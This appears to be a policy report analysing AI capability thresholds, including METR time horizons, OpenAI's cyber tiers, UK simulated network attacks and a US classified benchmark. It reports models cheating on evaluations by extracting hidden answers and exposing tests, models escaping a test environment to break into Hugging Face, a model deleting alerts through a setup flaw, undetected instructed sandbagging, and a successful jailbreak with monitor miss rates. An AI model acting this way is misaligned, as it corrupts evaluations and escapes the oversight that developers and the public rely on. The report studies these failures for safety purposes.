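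The two kinds of error push Anthropic's measurement in opposite directions. If nine of its 45 tasks had tests that no honest solution could pass, the 21 that Opus 4.5 solved would be 58% of the remaining 36, above the cutoff. If instead all 45 tests were sound but the model had memorised the answers to five of the tasks it solved, excluding those five would leave it with 16 of 40, or 40%. The score alone doesn't show which side of the cutoff the model belongs on.

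OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later found problems with it too. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change to their own project, so other valid solutions to the same problem can fail them.

### A twofold acceleration

By 2026 Anthropic's criterion was a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress that it could attribute to AI, rather than a benchmark score. In July 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration and was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers.

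The pace of progress is a much more direct indicator of the feared harm than the share of bugs a model can fix, but it is slow to measure. If Anthropic watched for six months to confirm that a doubled pace was sustained, a year's worth of progress at the old pace would have happened before the tier applied. The company would also have to separate AI's effect from that of hiring more people and buying more chips, which speed up research too.

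Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate part of the effect from a figure Anthropic published. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher, provided the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. He notes that others at METR disagree.

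A simple model shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let a researcher's output be proportional to

code^a × other work^(1−a),

where a is the importance of code. If other work stays constant and code rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^a. With a at one-third, that is exactly two. If each line of the new code is worth only half as much as before, the useful increase is fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

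Doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of progress, because they also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing have equal weight in the same kind of formula, doubling labour alone multiplies the pace by √2, or about 1.4, and doubling the pace takes four times the labour. The staff survey's limit of three times normal productivity would multiply the pace by about 1.7. On these assumptions, the survey limit is stricter than the newer criterion of a twofold acceleration, but if computing mattered less, the newer criterion could be the stricter one.

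### Reading METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours.

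If t is the human time, H the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b).

A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours and a steepness of one has a predicted success rate of 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, on a one-hour task. The rate is 50% on a four-hour task and 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. If the steepness were one-half, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon only 15 minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be four hours. A company that wants to leave a model working without supervision should care more about the 80% figure.

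Evaluators also use time horizons for hacking tasks, but METR's main measure covers software work, which makes it an obvious candidate for an AI-research cutoff. The uncertainty in these estimates is a problem even for a fairly ordinary model. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so a four-hour cutoff would fall inside the range. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement, partly because it saw no critical changes in how OpenAI had designed and trained it.

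METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found it much harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. It also included code in its trial submissions to expose hidden tests.

| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
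|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

A 40-hour cutoff, roughly a working week, would exclude the model under the standard method but include it under the other two. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the longer tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

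METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical tier. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

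In open-source projects, experienced volunteers called maintainers decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that five AI models had written to solve 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written the changes.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this baseline, so a 34% approval rate became an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests. Some rejected changes had poor style, while others failed to fix the original problem or broke other parts of the program. METR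 notes that the models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after feedback.

The maintainers also saw 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid change for only one problem. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR checked whether it had rejected one that a model wrote. A model's answer can be wrong even when the test is unfair. METR's sample was also small and not limited to the hardest problems.

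Developers' working time is a more direct measure of uplift. In METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though leading models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time.

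The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, attempts to adjust for the missing developers and tasks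 and estimates a speedup of about 20%. It uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect and does not present this figure as a best guess.

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, well short of the doubling that Anthropic's employees reported for Opus 4.5. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in speedup, because those employees used a newer model heavily. But METR warns that developers' estimates of their speedup can be unreliable, which is a serious problem for a tier that depends on a staff survey. Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold is safer than it looks if the employees overestimated their gains, but if they underestimated them, Anthropic could miss the acceleration that the survey is supposed to detect.

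### Research without an answer key

Unlike bug fixes and speed tests, much AI research doesn't produce results that a computer can check, because a researcher has to decide which idea to pursue and what evidence would settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data.

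Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The two agents handled the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing set-ups, which surprised most of the colleagues whom the researchers had asked for predictions beforehand. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped these after small, weak tests and failed to find better ones. One agent tried a few detection methods without success and concluded that no method of that type could work. Each agent had an AI reviewer that never recommended acceptance,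 and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent used better data, but it used up its budget in just over two days and its paper had most of the same faults. A SWE-bench cutoff would not detect these weaknesses, which fit the complaint of Anthropic's staff that Opus 4.5 did well on specified tasks but lacked an overall grasp of the goal.

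Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. They have released most of the material so that others can judge it.

It is harder to say whether AI progress depends on this kind of research. If companies can improve their models mainly by having agents try thousands of variations against a measurable target, agents with poor scientific judgement could still accelerate progress dramatically. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter. If so, the speed tests that Opus 4.5 passed would be the more worrying evidence.

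People often object that all of these field results describe old models. The newest model in the maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first developer trial used tools from early 2025. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits what that model can do in frontier AI research. The objection has some merit, since the developers who took part in both METR trials went from slower to apparently faster with AI in less than a year. But it does not show how well a current model would do, and GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of the failures of Opus 4.8.

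METR's developer trials, like the laboratory trial in biology, take too long to inform a release decision. Kirgis and colleagues used a much faster design, which took six days for the agent and a few more for the reviewers. A company could run several such tests before each release if it could keep finding researchers willing to share unpublished questions.

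## OpenAI's cyber tiers and the UK's simulated network attacks

Cybersecurity tests can closely resemble the harm they are meant to predict. A developer can have a model break into a copy of a company's network, which takes many of the skills a criminal would need, but can't have it help someone make a weapon from a virus. A cyber score should therefore track harm better than a score on virology questions does. OpenAI relies on such tests for its two cyber tiers, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also runs simulated attacks.

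### What High and Critical mean

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High tier if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice.

The Critical tier also has two alternative conditions. The first is that the model can find zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in many hardened critical systems and turn them into exploits (working ways to take advantage of the flaws) without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

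A High model needs strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards suited to that tier. Writing those standards is not enough to resume development, because the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

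OpenAI designed both tiers to prevent severe harm, which by its definition means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold for catastrophe: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that destroyed $20 billion of property would count as a catastrophe under that law but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

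The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and says the Critical threshold sounds "extremely high". It also warns that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. The definition of High could include this kind of help, because it gives automation as an example of how a model could remove a bottleneck. But the model works alone in all three tests that OpenAI has used for the tier, so they would not directly measure how much it helps a human hacker.

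### Three tests and a precaution

OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High cyber tier in November 2025 but expected capabilities to keep rising quickly. The next month, it was planning as though every new model could reach that tier, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first it treated as High.

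OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company chose its tests. It studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to increase the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI matched each skill with a test:

- In capture-the-flag challenges, the model exploits a flaw in a self-contained puzzle to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI used puzzles at a professional level and gave the model many attempts.
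- CVE-Bench contains real flaws in web applications. The model had to find and exploit them without seeing the source code, and OpenAI averaged its success over three attempts to measure consistency.
- Cyber Range consists of 15 scenarios in simulated networks, where the model has to plan an attack and chain several steps together. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

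GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag puzzles. It scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%, and passed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, up from eight. OpenAI said it was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three tests.

OpenAI considers excelling on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The puzzles have scripted solutions and omit much of the planning in a real campaign. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, which limits the damage the flaws it tests could cause. The simulated networks lack the defences of a hardened target and have less clutter than a long-used network, so the way in is easier to find. OpenAI therefore had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it could no longer rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called the model "our first model that hits 'high'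 for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported.

Some of the evidence for the change of tier was weak. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges, for a total of 102 attempts per model. If those attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two models would be about 4.5 percentage points, so a three-point gain could easily be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex had missed the tier because it wasn't consistent enough.

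The gain on Cyber Range was larger, but OpenAI had just added four scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed nine of the 11 older ones, or 82%, which is more than the 80% that GPT-5.3-Codex scored on all 15. A fixed cutoff of 80% would have put both models in the tier, the older one based on the old set and the newer one based on the new set. The scoring rule is also generous, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. This is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker might achieve, but it provides little information about how consistently the model succeeds.

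Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on average in 86% of attempts at network challenges and 72% of attempts at challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, scored higher, at 100% and 80%, perhaps because Irregular ran it with different software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer operations.

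For the High tier, OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model, GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, *Cyber Safety*). People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

These safeguards had known gaps. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second-stage monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts and 88.8% of the model's responses that it should have flagged. The UK institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find and because it could still detect and ban the people who used them.

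### A legal dispute over three words

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI uses a High cyber model widely inside the company, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

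OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate for long periods without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but it had explained its intended meaning in the system card published on the day of the release.

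The phrase appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. The Midas Project's reading is therefore more natural, although OpenAI can argue that the reason for a safeguard should determine when it applies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation also makes the duty depend on a second capability, long-range autonomy. The company says it has no robust tests of this capability and relies on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for autonomous work.

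The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A ruling against OpenAI would show that a company can be fined for misapplying its own tier. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The wording of the Critical tier caused a similar argument in July, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…*, quotes several people who thought the models had met the definition. The models had operated for days without direction and used previously unknown flaws. But the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's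 questions about the tier. It later designated a different model as its first at the Critical level, so it had not given either of these two that rating.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

That model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the model's files, and monitored all of its work as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements, but did not halt the whole project.

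OpenAI had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack and early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards during training. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation, and the company released the model two days later.

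OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents much stronger evidence than the company had for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it succeeded against a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a second test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

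Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

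Whether Astra meets the definition depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many". OpenAI's detailed expert tests covered one browser and one operating system, although Irregular's successes covered a range of other products. The designation still seems justified, because waiting for proof that Astra could compromise the best-defended systems would mean releasing a model with strong attack capabilities under weaker safeguards. The designation also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to designate the model too early.

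Astra came with stronger safeguards than GPT-5.3-Codex. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitors can interrupt the model if its actions or reasoning suggest it is exceeding its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced functions.

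OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave models extremely hard or impossible cyber tasks and left the surrounding infrastructure open to attack as a shortcut. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use the shortcut in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra will be reliable in other settings.

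Another result from the system card is more worrying for capability tiers in general. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't suggest that it concealed anything in its real evaluations. But a company that keeps a model out of a tier because of a low score needs to know that the score reflects the model's full ability, and OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance.

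### The UK's 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute's main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network. The model starts with limited access and must move through the network to reach its final target. Each step depends on earlier ones, so skill at isolated puzzles is not enough. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts when the institute first tested it in 2026, and in six of ten in a later round. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

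Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes and about 31% to 83% for six. The institute's results therefore show that both models can complete the attack, but not which is better at it or how much Mythos Preview improved between the two rounds.

Scores on a long chain can also change abruptly. If a model completes each step with probability s, independently of the others, it completes all 32 with probability s³².

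| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would probably fail all ten attempts and look harmless. If its success rate rose to about 98%, it would complete more than half of its attempts. This is only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry one that fails. But it suggests that a cutoff based on completed attacks would give little warning, and that evaluators should also record how many steps a model completes.

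The institute has also estimated how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing, much as METR does with its time horizons for software. In late 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results above that trend. The institute also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizon on software tasks.

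The difference matters for planning safeguards. Going from one-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks takes about 4.3 doublings, which is nearly three years at eight months each but only about a year and a half at 4.2 months. A few strong new models can substantially change the estimated doubling time, so a regulator shouldn't base a deadline on either figure alone.

### Networks that fight back

The institute's simulated network has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. A real company may notice an intruder and shut down the affected machines. If defenders had a 5% chance of detecting and ending the attack at each of the 32 steps, the chance of completing every step undetected would be 0.95³², or about 19%. A model that succeeds 60% of the time without defenders would then succeed about 12% of the time.

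OpenAI's Cyber Range includes a small test of this kind. In one scenario, the network temporarily locks a model out if it triggers too many alerts. GPT-5.3-Codex first succeeded by exploiting an unintended weakness in the test set-up that let it delete the alerts. It failed after OpenAI fixed the weakness. The first result is still some evidence of the model's ability, because finding the weakness took skill and real networks contain mistakes too.

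Irregular measures evasion, the ability to get past detection and other defences, separately from other attack skills. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged a 53% success rate on evasion challenges in February, and Astra averaged 52% in September. Over the same period, success rates rose from 72% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, and from 86% to 100% for network attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the set of challenges may have changed. If it holds, models have become much better at breaking in but no better at avoiding detection. A score that averages the three skills would then overstate the growth in danger to well-monitored organisations, though not to a small firm with nobody watching its network.

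None of these tests puts a model against a skilled security team that is actively hunting for it, so attacking a well-defended bank would be much harder than completing the UK simulation. The simulation is therefore most useful for identifying models that probably can't carry out such an attack, since a model that fails on an undefended network is unlikely to succeed on a defended one.

### How fast the tests wear out

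OpenAI's cyber tests saturated within months of becoming important to its decisions.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 27% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 76% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025); retired by September 2026 |
| CVE-Bench | 87% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 90% (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026); retired by September 2026 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved at least once | None (GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026) | 9 of 10 (Astra, September 2026) |
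| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | 68.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 99.2% (Astra, September 2026) |

The first two rows are tests that OpenAI used to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in the High tier. Seven months later, OpenAI had stopped using both. SRE-Bench, which measures how well a model can work out what a program does without its source code, first appeared in the Astra system card, and scores on it were already close to the maximum.

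Some of the high scores also reflect memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to build exploits for known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers. On one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

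OpenAI defines its High and Critical cyber tiers in words rather than by a numerical cutoff, which would have needed a new value for each new test. The definitions have stayed the same while the tests changed, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgement that each test fits them.

### A bigger budget can change the tier

A model's cyber score also depends on how long testers let it work, which they usually measure in tokens. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult tasks after 50 million tokens and tens of hours. Astra's first success against the browser took 29 hours, so a team that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure.

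Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack for every 10 million tokens it uses, and that each block of tokens amounts to a fresh attempt. With a budget of n such blocks, its chance of success is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of success is 5% at 10 million tokens, 40% at 100 million, and 64% at 200 million. If the cutoff is a 50% success rate, the same model falls below it at 100 million tokens and above it at 200 million. Real attempts are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a model can keep repeating the same wrong idea. A larger budget also won't help with a task the model can't do at all.

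The right test budget depends on the attacker in the threat model. A criminal gang might give up after spending a few thousand dollars, while a government could pay for thousands of attempts on a valuable target. Attacks also become cheaper as prices fall and models become more efficient. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Anyone who sets a cutoff on a cyber score, including the US government with its classified benchmark, should therefore specify a budget and raise it as attacks become cheaper. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since longer runs or better tools might reveal more.

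### Whether cyber tests measure risk at all

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that assessing risk requires more than a good measure of a model's capability. Evaluators also have to consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied this approach to models that assist human hackers and judged the risk moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage. The models usually complied with requests but were only moderately accurate.

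Their paper appeared when most cyber tests consisted of questions or short puzzles, and full attack simulations address part of its criticism. A model that completes 32 dependent steps has shown it can plan, recover from mistakes and combine skills, which separate puzzles can't establish. Irregular's cost estimates also address whether using the model is cheaper than hiring someone, which matters to attackers.

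The simulations provide much less evidence about whether criminals will use models this way. A criminal who already makes money from stolen passwords may have no reason to try a 32-step attack. If one does want to try, the public version of a model may refuse to help, or the company may close the account. The critic of OpenAI's framework argues that misuse is relatively low-stakes when people can reach a model only through its developer's servers, because small incidents will probably come to light before large ones and the developer can then withdraw the model.

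That argument is weaker for a model that anyone can download, since nobody can withdraw it. It also doesn't cover attacks that no user requested. In the Hugging Face case, the attackers were models under test inside OpenAI, so neither account bans nor limits on public access would have stopped them. Because the developer supplies the computing budget and the opportunity for this kind of attack, a capability score leaves out fewer of the steps between ability and harm.

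## The US "covered frontier model" and its classified benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump created a US government tier for models with strong hacking skills through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Models in this tier are called "covered frontier models". The government keeps both its benchmark and its cutoff secret, while OpenAI publishes descriptions of its own cyber tiers and many of its test results.

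### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The benchmarking process includes the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its model scored.

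Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for releasing AI models.

The tier depends only on cyber capability, so a model that was weak at hacking but could help a novice make a biological virus would not be covered. The order also does not require any safeguards for covered models. It is meant to give defenders a head start. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* explains that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can fix them.

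An earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony and said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that step and public release. Suppose a model can find 3,000 flaws and the partners can fix 50 a day, so that fixing them all would take 60 days. If the developer released the model to the public 14 days after giving it to the partners, 2,300 flaws would remain, and attackers could use the model to find them unless its safeguards prevented this.

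It is also unclear whether the tests that determine coverage count toward the 30 days. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out that the order does not define when the period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

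Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". This is true if the NSA can obtain the model without the developer's help, for example after public release, but the NSA would normally need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers may decline to take part, leaving gaps in coverage.

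### Restrictions before the framework was due

The government had restricted models from two companies before the framework's deadline of 1 August. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The shutdown lasted 19 days, De Mooy reports. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI did not want such restrictions to become standard long-term practice, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

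The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps are in effect a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the right. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. But the government can use export controls separately from the order, and a company that has seen a rival lose its customers for 19 days has good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request.

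Two cases in one month are weak evidence of how the completed framework will work, and the Center for American Progress concedes the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But neither restriction appears to have depended on a benchmark score. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that the government can suspend a company's main product "under criteria the public has never seen".

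### The unpublished framework

The White House met its August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Staff from leading technology companies previewed it at the White House on 4 August. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

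The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is also making less evidence public. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

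In September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. On 3 December they agreed with the administration to hire external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These audits may show whether a company follows its own procedures, but they wouldn't show where the NSA has set its cutoff. A federal task force is also due to report in early 2027 on subjects including standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

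### Open models and the UK institute

Three unnamed people familiar with the framework said it would exempt open models, whose files anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). If so, the framework could treat two models with the same score on the classified benchmark differently, depending on how their developers distribute them.

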